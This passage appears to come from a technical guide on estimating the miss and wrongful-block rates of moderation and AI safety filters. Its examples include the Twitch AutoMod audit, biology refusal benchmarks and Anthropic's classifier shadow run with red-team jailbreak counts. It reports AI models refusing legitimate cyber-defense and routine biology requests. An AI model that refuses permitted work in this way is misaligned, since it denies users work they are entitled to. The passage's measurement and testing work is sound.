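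Two labelers can produce four combinations of answers, whose shares must add up to 1, so one population supplies only three independent numbers. The unknowns are p, and s and e for each labeler, which makes five. In 1980 Hui and Walter solved this by using two populations, which supply six numbers for six unknowns: two prevalences and four error rates. As *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains, the method requires that the populations differ in prevalence, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the tests' errors are independent once the true status is fixed. The chance that both labelers mark an item is then:

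s₁s₂p + e₁e₂(1 − p)

Dawid and Skene published a related method for any number of raters in 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies it to AI judges, estimating how common each true answer is and each judge's error rates. A typical calculation starts from the majority vote, estimates each judge's errors, gives the more reliable judges more weight, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The method also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. In Kohli's test, this method and accuracy-based weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

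Assuming independence can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Two labelers check 10,000 posts from each of two forums, with 400 violations in the first and 200 in the second. Half of the violations use coded language that neither labeler understands. Each labeler independently catches 90% of the rest, and neither flags a post that isn't a violation.

| | Violations | Both mark | Only labeler 1 | Only labeler 2 | Neither marks |
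|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forum | 400 | 162 | 18 | 18 | 202 |
| Second forum | 200 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 101 |

The company can't tell the last column apart from the acceptable posts. Hui and Walter's model fits the remaining counts perfectly with 200 violations in the first forum, 100 in the second and a recall of 90% for each labeler, but the true recall is 45%. Since the fit is perfect, no test of fit can reveal this error.

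Medical researchers know this weakness well. A study of a disease in sheep and goats, *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, added terms to its model for dependence between two blood tests that measure the same biological process. Two AI judges with the same policy text in their prompts may be dependent in a similar way.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if judges' errors may depend on each other in any way, their labels alone are compatible with every prevalence from 0% to 100%. No amount of agreement between the judges can rule out that their answers are unrelated to the truth. Estimating prevalence therefore requires outside evidence about the judges' accuracy, and even that may give only a range. For example, if a judge marks 0.1036% of passed items as violations,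 and separate tests show that it catches at least 80% of violations and wrongly marks at most 0.15% of acceptable items, the true prevalence among passed items is between 0% and 0.13%.

### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. A company can estimate its total misses the same way from two lists of misses. Suppose an audit finds 60 misses, user reports find 50, and 20 are on both lists. The audit found 20 of the 50 reported misses, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all misses, there are 60 / 0.4 = 150 in total. The two lists contain 90 different misses, so neither source found the other 60.

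*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which compares official and church records of deaths, gives a formula for the number missing from both lists. It multiplies the number found only by one source by the number found only by the other, then divides by the number found by both. Here that gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Because the overlap is so small, the 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 110 to 190, even if every assumption holds.

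Capture-recapture mainly assumes that being on one list does not change a miss's chance of being on the other. If an audit draws passed items at random with known probabilities and auditors recognize every violation, the company can estimate the total number of misses by weighting the violations found, and doesn't need capture-recapture. A company is more likely to want the method when auditors searched where they expected trouble, but then the independence assumption is doubtful.

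Obvious violations are easier for both users and auditors to spot. Suppose there are really 350 misses:

| | Misses | Found by audit | Found by reports | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Subtle | 300 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 350 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

The lists' totals are unchanged, so the company would still estimate 150. Positive dependence makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, while negative dependence does the opposite. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because dependence between sources can't be detected with only two.

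Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, reject the method for moderation. They argue that an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail an audit and to draw an appeal. Because the chance of detection also varies sharply between removals, they call the estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness". Their paper is purely theoretical, but the argument applies equally to misses found by audits and user reports. If the company is confident that misses found by audits are also more likely to be reported by users, it can still treat 150 as a rough minimum, which is more informative than the 90 it has found.

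Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from incomplete logs, in tests where the true count was known. Two logs that lost records in the same outages gave a 95% interval containing the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Combining them with a record of what the actions had finally changed raised this to 269. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, but counting them all as failures would still leave 269 successes in 300.

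In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that left no trace in the final record. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so the problem couldn't be seen from its width. A moderation team wouldn't see the problem in its results either, so it has to consider how its sources work to judge whether they are likely to miss the same things.

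### Planted test items

A company can also create violating items, send them through the pipeline and count how many the pipeline blocks. This measures recall directly, because the company knows the right answer for each item and chooses how many violations to send. If the pipeline blocks 800 of 1,000 planted items, recall on items of that kind is 80%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Reaching similar precision with a random sample of passed items would take hundreds of thousands of labels. The company can measure s and e in the same way by planting items in reviewers' queues.

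Testing with planted items covers only the kinds of violation the tester thought of. Suppose a filter catches 95% of familiar threats and 20% of threats in a new slang, and the two kinds are equally common in real traffic. True recall is 57.5%, but a tester who doesn't know the slang will report 95%. Planted items also have to look like real traffic, since a filter may react to a new account or a burst of similar messages.

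### The Twitch AutoMod audit

Outsiders can also use planted items if the platform lets them post where ordinary users won't see the posts. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, did this on Twitch, a live-streaming service whose AutoMod tool holds suspect chat messages until the streamer or a moderator allows or rejects them. The researchers created private streams, turned on all four filters for discrimination and slurs at the strictest setting, and used one bot to send more than 107,000 comments from four research data sets. A second bot recorded the messages that appeared in chat, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held.

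| Data set | Miss rate | Wrongful-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (social media posts) | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly without slurs) | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (from Twitter) | 94% | 3% |
| Overall | 78% | 16% |

AutoMod evidently relied heavily on slurs to detect hate. Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful messages that it had missed and replaced the group names with slurs for those groups. AutoMod then caught all 110. They also had a language model use 20 sensitive phrases in harmless sentences that were educational or empowering. AutoMod held 98.5% of these sentences at the strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one, although Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words in empowering contexts.

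The wrongful-block rate ranged from 2% to 98.5%, depending on which messages the researchers planted. None of these figures is AutoMod's error rate on real Twitch chat, which would depend on how often each kind of message occurs there. The audit still gives strong evidence that AutoMod misses hate without slurs and blocks harmless uses of sensitive words. A single overall rate would have hidden both weaknesses.

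Some test messages, including 55% of the hateful messages about sexuality, sex or gender, vanished before AutoMod could act on them. Most of the vanished messages contained slurs, and the researchers suspect that an undocumented upstream filter removed them. An outside tester who recorded only what appeared in the chat would have attributed those blocks to AutoMod.

### Blind spots shared by filter, reviewer and auditor

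Suppose that in the million-item example another 200 passed posts contain a coded threat that the company's rulebook doesn't mention. Reviewers and auditors learned the rules from it, so they label these posts acceptable. Even a complete audit would find only the other 40 misses and put recall at 96%, but recall is 80% when all 240 misses are counted.

Extra checks inside the company don't necessarily help. Experts who apply the same rulebook will put the same mistake into the golden set, and an AI judge that reads the rulebook will agree with them. If users report the posts, reviewers will reject the reports. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, describe the equivalent problem for wrongful removals. When the filter, the second review and the audit all misread a policy in the same way, the audit overstates precision and fewer appeals succeed. They recommend varied evaluators, adversarial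 tests and fresh test sets, but expect these only to reduce the problem.

A more independent standard needs labelers who know the communities and languages involved and did not learn the policy from the company's training material. They should label items without seeing the filter's score or an earlier verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the AI judge's answer, which pulls people toward agreeing with it. The company should also keep the test items away from anyone who tunes the filter.

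Outside reviewers also need their own definition of a violation. Agarwal and colleagues count a removal as wrong only if it breaks the platform's own standard. This test is reasonable for checking whether a company applies its rules, but it cannot show that the rules overlook a kind of harm. Evidence from outside the labeling process, such as fraud losses or police reports, can show this, but only for harm that somebody recorded.

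Random sampling alone is a slow way to find such a gap. A sample of 10,000 passed items would contain about two of the 200 coded threats, and an outside reviewer would have to recognize them. Someone who already knows the code can tell the company what to search for, and reviewers can then label a sample of the matching posts.

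## Measuring wrongful blocks and using appeals and reports as limits

Wrongful blocks are much easier to sample than misses because the log lists every blocked item, and many of those items are errors when violations are rare. In the million-item example, stage 1 blocks 1,799 items, 999 of them wrongly. The company needs about 75 labels to estimate the number of wrongful blocks to within 20%, compared with 480,000 for the stage's misses.

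### Re-reviewing a sample of blocked items

To measure a stage's precision, the company draws a random sample of the items that the stage blocked and has reviewers label them without knowing what the filter decided. It can then calculate the stage's wrongful-block rate:

wrongful-block rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − prevalence)

For stage 1 this is 0.18% × 56% / 99.9%, or about 0.1%. A rough estimate of prevalence is enough, because the divisor is close to 1 when violations are rare.

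Each stage needs its own sample, and its rates should be based only on the items that reached it. A single sample of everything the two-stage pipeline blocked would give a precision of 32%, although precision is 44% for stage 1 and 14% for stage 2.

A filter with a low wrongful-block rate can still have poor precision. Stripe's *How we built it* says that the company's fraud filter, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If that prevalence includes the fraud that Radar stops, wrongful blocks are about as common as fraudulent payments, so only about half of Radar's blocks would be right even if it caught every fraud.

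A moderation system with high precision can still make many errors. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automatically, and reported that 97.6% of the automated decisions were correct. The other 2.4% would be about 2.5 million wrongful removals.

Reviewer mistakes distort the estimated rate of wrongful blocks most when precision is high. If 99% of a filter's blocks are right but reviewers fail to recognize 10% of violations, about 11% of the blocks will look wrongful instead of 1%. As with misses, the remedy is a second review, here of every block that the first reviewers judged wrong.

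Existing labels can also be incomplete. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) tested a method for finding payment fraud that flagged 466 accounts. The platform had labeled only 81 of them as fraudulent, for an apparent precision of 17%. About 15 months later, the researchers checked 20 of the other 385 accounts at random and found that the platform had deactivated all 20, with case notes consistent with payment fraud. Even using the lower end of the 95% interval for this small sample, the estimated precision across all flagged accounts was about 87%. The platform's decisions could be wrong, but checking 20 accounts was enough to show that the 17% figure was unreliable.

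### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

An AI company can also run requests it knows are harmless through its pipeline and count the refusals. Outsiders can do the same. Ordinary requests seldom trigger a filter, so testers usually write harmless requests that share a topic or vocabulary with harmful ones.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for biology, built at SecureBio, an organization that evaluates biological risks from AI. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts: 249 high-risk ones that a model should refuse for everyone, 149 dual-use ones that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 that it should always answer. Ten of the 24 themes in the last group border on dangerous topics. The researchers send each prompt ten times. A block by the company's filter counts as a refusal, and three AI graders vote on all other responses.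 An answer with warnings counts as an answer, but generic information in place of what the user asked for counts as a refusal.

SecureBio used this test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that OpenAI had turned off its biology filters for the earlier capability tests, so those tests could not measure the complete pipeline. SecureBio tested the safeguards separately after the model's limited release in June 2026. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models in SecureBio's tests. It answered 99% of safe prompts.

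A 1% refusal rate on 144 safe prompts is one or two prompts. If the 144 were a random sample of similar questions, the true rate could be as high as 4% or 5%. Sending each prompt ten times doesn't add new questions. The test also counts a refused dual-use prompt as correct, because its scoring is based on an ordinary user. A virologist with a legitimate need for the answer would call some of those refusals wrongful blocks, but they don't affect the 99% figure.

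The 1% is also not the wrongful-block rate in real traffic. Suppose a filter blocks 20% of harmless questions near the boundary and 0.1% of other harmless questions. It will block 10% of a test set that contains equal numbers of both, but only 0.3% of harmless traffic if 1% of that traffic is near the boundary. The company should therefore measure each kind of request separately and weight the results by how common each kind is. The test set should also include some very simple questions, because borderline questions alone would not have revealed that Fable 5's filter reacted to "What is protein?"

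Even a small rate of wrongful blocks matters when nearly all requests are harmless. If GPT-5.6 Sol's two rates did apply to a million biology questions, 1,000 of them dangerous, the pipeline would refuse 660 dangerous questions and 9,990 harmless ones.

Results can also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four models twice, the second time on July 2, 2026, only weeks after the first:

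| Model | Risky prompts refused, first test | Risky prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

These figures combine the high-risk and dual-use prompts. Refusals of safe prompts changed by at most about 2 percentage points for any of the four. In the first test, none of Gemini's refusals came from an outside filter, but in July almost all did. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the changes to companies modifying their safeguards. Gemini's result is good evidence that a company can reduce misses without adding many wrongful blocks, at least on these prompts.

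Harder test sets give much higher refusal rates. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard, usually in an attached file. In one routine task, the agents were asked for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. The 16 combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, probably because the routine tasks contained more alarming words. Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that a model should never refuse a routine task, so the refusal rates on these tasks measure strictness and can't be read directly as wrongful-block rates.

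Their results also show why testers should record which stage refused each task. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4%. The blocked tasks never reached the model, so removing the filter could leave the total refusal rate anywhere from 4% to 44%.

Testers can use matched prompts to separate the effect of risk from that of topic. *RefusalBench* (2026), by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, has 47 groups of three biology prompts that share the same framing but differ in risk (benign, borderline and dual-use). They argue that a refusal rate alone ranks models wrongly, and also use Youden's J, which subtracts the refusal rate on harmless items from the rate on harmful ones. In the BioTIER results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of risky prompts (96.4%) but also refused 23.7% of safe ones, so its J is about 73 points.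 Claude Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer risky prompts but scores at least 81. J is still a crude measure because it weights a percentage point of either error equally, even though harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones.

A company can measure wrongful refusals without inventing prompts if it has a setting in which all requests are legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 requests from an authorized cyber-defense competition, so every refusal was wrongful. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates from 6.6% to 19.5%. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. The paper calls this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, but the percentages imply that only about one prompt in 20 contained it, so about seven in eight refusals must have had some other cause.

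### Releasing a random share of blocked items

Re-review gives only a reviewer's opinion of whether a block was right. Fraud teams can sometimes do better by letting a few blocked payments through and waiting to see whether the cardholder disputes the charge. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's filter, works through an invented example with a million payments. The filter scores 100,000 of them above its blocking threshold, but the company releases a random 5% of those:

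| | Payments | Outcome known | Legitimate | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 900,000 | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Above the threshold | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Each released payment stands for 20, so an estimated 20,000 legitimate and 80,000 fraudulent payments were above the threshold. Precision is 80%, and recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The wrongful-block rate is 20,000 out of 910,000, or 2.2%.

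Releasing 5% of all payments wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the filter is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. The company then weights the outcomes as it would in an audit with unequal sampling probabilities, and large weights make the estimates unstable in the same way. Stripe's first chart of precision and recall over 90-day periods jumped whenever a released payment with a very high score entered or left the period.

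A fraudster whose card is declined often tries again, so the attempts in a payment session are not independent. Manapat therefore suggests releasing or blocking them all together.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes more elaborate ways to choose which blocked payments to release, such as favoring those the model is uncertain about. The filter may learn more per dollar lost from these methods, but the company can use the results to estimate error rates only if every blocked payment had a known chance of release.

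Random release is acceptable when the harm is small and the company can compensate for it. Manapat imagines a risk team with a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately lets through. A platform might release some suspected spam in the same way. It can't release images of child sexual abuse, and an AI company shouldn't release one in 20 blocked answers about weaponizing a pathogen to find out what the user does next. The company can instead re-review the blocks to find out whether most are wrong. It can also have the model write the answer without showing it to the user, and ask specialists whether the answer would have been dangerous.

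Regulation or product requirements often rule out releasing blocked payments, even in finance, according to Tocker's *Virtual Control Group* (2022). Tocker instead estimates how many blocked payments were fraudulent from the outcomes of similar payments that went through. In a test on public credit-card data, a simulated filter blocked the 100 riskiest payments, and Tocker matched each to ten allowed payments with similar predicted risk. The estimated share of fraud among the blocked payments was off by 3.3 percentage points on average. This figure needs some caution because some other entries in the same table are impossible, such as a root-mean-square error smaller than the mean absolute error.

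The test was also fairly easy, because the data contained about 246 frauds and the filter blocked only 100 payments, leaving more than half of the frauds for comparison. A filter that stops nearly all fraud leaves few comparable cases. In Tocker's simulations, when the statistical model had the wrong form, the 95% intervals from the more accurate methods contained the true value only 72% to 76% of the time.

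### Why appeals cannot give the error rate

Appeals can provide labels for blocked items, but only for those that users contest. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Most decisions were never appealed, so this doesn't show that 30% of all decisions were wrong.

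Take two invented platforms that decide every appeal correctly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 40,000 | 300,000 |
| Share of wrongful removals appealed | 75% | 10% |
| Appeals against justified removals | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Total appeals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reversals | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Platforms A and B both reverse 30% of appeals, but 4% of A's removals were wrong, compared with 30% of B's. Someone who only has the appeal records can't tell which platform wrongly removes a larger share of content.

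The people who appeal are also not representative of everyone whose content is removed. A shop that loses its main sales page has a much stronger reason to appeal than someone who loses a comment, and some users never notice a removal or can't reach the appeal form. Cases that go beyond the platform are even less representative. The Commission reports that out-of-court bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in cases they closed in the first half of 2025, out of just over 1,800 disputes, but that figure includes only users who cared enough to go to an outside body.

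### Successful appeals as a minimum

Agarwal and colleagues use the same records only to set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Each successful appeal is a removal the platform has conceded was wrong, so there were at least as many wrongful removals as successful appeals. If few people appeal, this minimum will be far below the true number, but it will still be valid. Their paper is theoretical and reports no data, so it can't show how informative such limits are in practice.

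In their illustration, a platform with a declared error budget of 3% makes 1,000,000 removals, so at most 30,000 should be wrong. It reverses 47,000 on appeal, which means at least 4.7% were wrong and the platform missed its target.

The platform might object that some reversals were unmerited, for example because it restored posts as a goodwill gesture. Let ε be the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error. The minimum number of wrongful removals is then (1 − ε) × 47,000, which is above 30,000 as long as:

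ε < 1 − 30,000 / 47,000 = 36.2%

The finding holds unless the platform was wrong to grant more than a third of the appeals it granted. The platform can check this by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of granted appeals without knowing the outcome. Wrongly rejected appeals don't weaken the finding, because they only make the count of reversals too low.

The platform also doesn't have to wait for every appeal. If all the reversals are merited, it has missed the target once the count passes 30,000, which is about 64% of the eventual 47,000. A platform heading for 150,000 reversals would reach that point after 20% of them. Checking every day doesn't raise the risk of a false alarm, because the count of reversals already made has no sampling error.

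### A ceiling on recall from user reports

Confirmed reports provide the matching limit for misses. Let C be the number of items that the platform left up and later removed after a user reported them, and δ the share of those that were not really misses. There are then at least (1 − δ)C misses. If T is the number of violating items that the platform correctly removed, recall can be no higher than:

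T / (T + (1 − δ)C)

Nobody knows T exactly. Because a larger T raises this ceiling, the platform has to use the largest value T could have. The number of removals, D, is one such maximum, and subtracting the merited reversals gives a tighter one:

T ≤ D − (1 − ε)R

where R is the number of reversals. Suppose the platform with 1,000,000 removals and 47,000 reversals also confirms 140,000 reported misses. If all the reversals and reports are valid, T is at most 953,000 and recall is at most 953,000 in 1,093,000, or 87.2%. Using all 1,000,000 removals as the maximum raises the ceiling only to 87.7%. A recall target of 95% is out of reach either way, and would stay out of reach unless more than about 62% of the confirmed reports were not real misses.

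Estimating T by multiplying the number of removals by an audit's precision estimate can give a false ceiling on recall. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with 100 removals, all correct, and five misses, so true recall is 95.2%. If the audit estimates precision at 95%, the calculated ceiling is 95%, which is below the true recall. Using the upper end of the audit's confidence interval is safer, although it will still occasionally be wrong.

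### Same cohort, evidence and standard

These limits hold only if every reversal counted is of a removal in the group being judged, regardless of when the appeal was decided. Suppose 20,000 of the 47,000 reversals made in March were of posts removed in February. Then only 27,000 of March's removals have been reversed, which is 2.7% and within the budget. The platform must also count each removal once and leave out posts that it restored in bulk for other reasons.

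Comparing mismatched figures can easily produce a misleading result, as TikTok's published data show. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 175,302,085 videos removed worldwide and 8,360,780 reinstated, or 4.8%. This is twice the 2.4% error rate that TikTok reported for automated removals in the EU, but the two rates cover different regions, periods and kinds of removal. Some of the reinstated videos may also have been removed in an earlier quarter. Agarwal and colleagues consider mismatched records the most likely reason for an apparent breach and recommend checking for them first.

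The second review must also use the same evidence and standard as the first. If a user explains that a graphic photo came from a medical course, the platform may restore it even though the removal was reasonable given what the filter could see. If the platform restores posts whenever it is in doubt, a reversal doesn't show that the removal was wrong under the normal standard. The ε term can allow for a limited number of such cases, but a lenient appeals policy makes the comparison invalid.

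We can conclude that the platform missed a target only if it also set one beforehand for this group of removals, independently of the appeals. If a platform defines its error rate as the share of removals overturned on appeal, the appeals can never contradict that rate.

The recall ceiling has a stricter condition. The count of removals must include those made by every system that removes the relevant kind of content. If a separate system had correctly removed another 2,000,000 violating items in the example, the ceiling would be 95.5% and the 95% target would be possible again. A platform with several overlapping filters may find this condition hard to meet.

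### Comparing reversals with an audit

A platform that hasn't declared a target might instead compare its reversals with an audit. It would re-review a random sample of removals, calculate the highest plausible number of wrongful removals, and raise an alarm if merited reversals exceeded that number. Agarwal and colleagues first built this check, then proved that it can't detect poor moderation.

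Suppose 2% of 1,000,000 removals are wrong and an audit covers 1,000 of the removals. A typical audit would give an upper limit of about 29,000 wrongful removals, while reversals can't exceed the 20,000 that were actually wrong. If moderation gets worse and 10% of removals are wrong, the typical upper limit rises to about 119,000, but reversals can't exceed 100,000. Reversals can exceed the audit's upper limit and set off the alarm only if that limit is below the true number of wrongful removals. With a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, this happens at most 2.5% of the time, however bad the moderation is.

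An alarm is still worth investigating because it may reveal a biased audit or mismatched records. It can also occur by chance if the platform runs many comparisons. Across 20 independent groups of removals, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 39.7%. Comparing reversals with the audit's central estimate instead of its upper limit would make the check sensitive to quality, but it could raise a false alarm about half the time when nearly every wrongful removal had been reversed.

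### When the check finds nothing

Comparing reversals with a declared target can detect poor moderation, but meeting the target proves very little. Platform B in the earlier example wrongly removed 300,000 items and reversed 30,000 of those removals, so it would just meet a 3% error budget despite an error rate of 30%. It could also improve its result by granting fewer appeals, even if it wrongly removed just as many items.

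Sometimes the check cannot find a problem. If users can appeal only 25,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 removals, reversals cannot exceed 2.5% of removals. Agarwal and colleagues would report such a result as "uninformative", and would want the platform to set the rule for using that label before looking at the data. If the check could have found a breach but did not, they would report only that it found no contradiction. To learn how many of the unappealed removals were wrong, the platform still has to review a random sample.

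## Testing a filter change before and after release

Appeals and reports provide evidence only after a filter has acted on real users. A company replacing a filter can find many of the new filter's errors earlier by testing the change in steps. It first runs the new filter on stored traffic, then in shadow mode, where the filter processes live traffic but its decisions are not enforced. It reviews the items on which the old and new filters disagree. It then releases the new filter to some users while others keep the old one, and monitors the results with a rule for when to switch back.

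### Replay on stored traffic

In a replay, the company runs the new filter over items it has already handled and compares the new decisions with the old ones. This takes few resources and doesn't affect users. It quickly exposes a badly chosen threshold, a language the filter can't handle, or a drop in recall on violations that reviewers have already confirmed.

Most stored labels belong to items the old filter flagged. If the company treats unlabeled items as acceptable, it will count every violation that only the new filter catches as a wrongful block. Replaying logged requests also can't show how people would have reacted to a different decision. If a blocked request had gotten through, the user might have asked a more dangerous follow-up question, but the log contains only what happened under the old filter.

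The same method works for a change of model. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took stored conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labeled the results automatically. To test the method, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the rates of violating answers with the rates in real use. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as about 8 or 12.

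Comparing two replays cancels out errors that affect both. Using this comparison, OpenAI predicted that violating sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of conversation turns. This is fairly weak evidence of a real increase, because the statistical test would flag about one in ten unchanged categories by chance and OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories. The replay also left out conversations with images and conversations from users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement.

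### Shadow run

In a shadow run, the new filter processes live traffic, and the company records the filter's decisions without acting on them. The company learns how the filter handles current topics and whether it is fast enough. It also gets a list of items the filter would have blocked, and reviewers can label a sample of these to find wrongful blocks.

A shadow run also reveals some of the new filter's misses, because reviewers still see items that the old filter escalates and the new one would pass, as they did during PinSieve's shadow run at Pinterest. They don't see items that both filters pass. Since the new filter's decisions don't affect users yet, nobody appeals against its blocks or rewords a post to avoid them.

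The shadow filter also receives only what the upstream stages pass on, so if the company plans to change one of those stages at the same time, it should run both new stages in shadow together.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow run at Anthropic of a system meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations Claude already computes while answering. The probe screens every exchange but blocks nothing by itself. If its score passes a threshold, a second model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the request and the answer together. The final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the second model.

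The shadow run covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. If the probe had blocked every query it escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as many queries as the full system flagged.

The first version of the system had a flag rate of 0.38%, according to a 2025 paper. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change as an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues also built a more recent system of the same type, with separate classifiers for requests and answers, and it flagged only 0.073% of production queries. Compared with that system, the drop is about a third:

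| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries flagged | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

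The final system flagged more queries than either of the two before it, so the probe's main benefit was reducing computation. With the probe, the system used about an eighth as much computation as the earlier two-stage version and about a fortieth as much as the single classifier. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation used for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

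The shadow run did not estimate misses, so the evidence on those comes from testers who tried to get past each system. They found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system may well miss less, but one find is too few to be sure, and the testing conditions also changed between systems.

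The probe seems to add information. On the testers' exchanges, its scores correlated less with the second model's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits Yang's finding that two AI judges miss more of the same cases than a judge and a set of text patterns do.

### Reading a flag rate

Both rightful and wrongful flags contribute to a flag rate:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × wrongful-block rate

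A single flag rate is therefore compatible with very different filters. Here are two that each flag 500 of a million queries:

| | Harmful queries | Caught | Missed | Wrongful blocks | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 100 | 95 | 5 | 405 | 95% |
| Filter B | 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 50 | 45% |

The flag rate sets a maximum for wrongful blocks. With 500 flags, at most 500 blocks can be wrongful, so when violations are rare, the true wrongful-block rate on harmless queries could be anywhere from zero to about 0.05%. Anthropic calls the 0.05% flag rate a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries.

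This maximum is an average over all users, and the rate may be much higher for some groups. If 1% of queries were about biology and every flagged query was a harmless one from that group, the filter would block 5% of biology queries. The risk is realistic because the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did.

A company can use a filter's flag rate to calculate an upper limit on its recall only if it also knows how common harmful queries are. If an audit found that 0.1% of queries were harmful, a filter that flagged 0.05% of queries could catch at most half of them. Without such an audit, a falling flag rate could reflect fewer wrongful blocks, more misses or less harmful traffic. A rising flag rate is just as ambiguous. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than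 those for previous models, and warns that the new safeguards can get in the way of harmless users.

### Reviewing the disagreements

To find which errors a new filter removes and which it adds, reviewers need to check only the posts that one filter flagged and the other didn't. Suppose a shadow run covers a million posts. The old filter alone flags 3,000, and a labeled sample shows that 20% of them violate policy. The new filter alone flags 1,000, of which 50% violate policy.

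| Flagged by | Posts | Violating | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter only | 3,000 | 600 | 2,400 |
| New filter only | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The new filter allows 2,400 acceptable posts that the old filter blocked and blocks 500 that the old filter allowed, a net decrease of 1,900 wrongful blocks. It also misses 600 violations that the old filter caught and catches 500 that the old filter missed, a net increase of 100 misses. The switch is worthwhile if a miss is less than 19 times as bad as a wrongful block.

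Posts that both filters flag, or both pass, get the same treatment before and after the switch. They cannot affect the difference between the filters, so the company doesn't have to label them.

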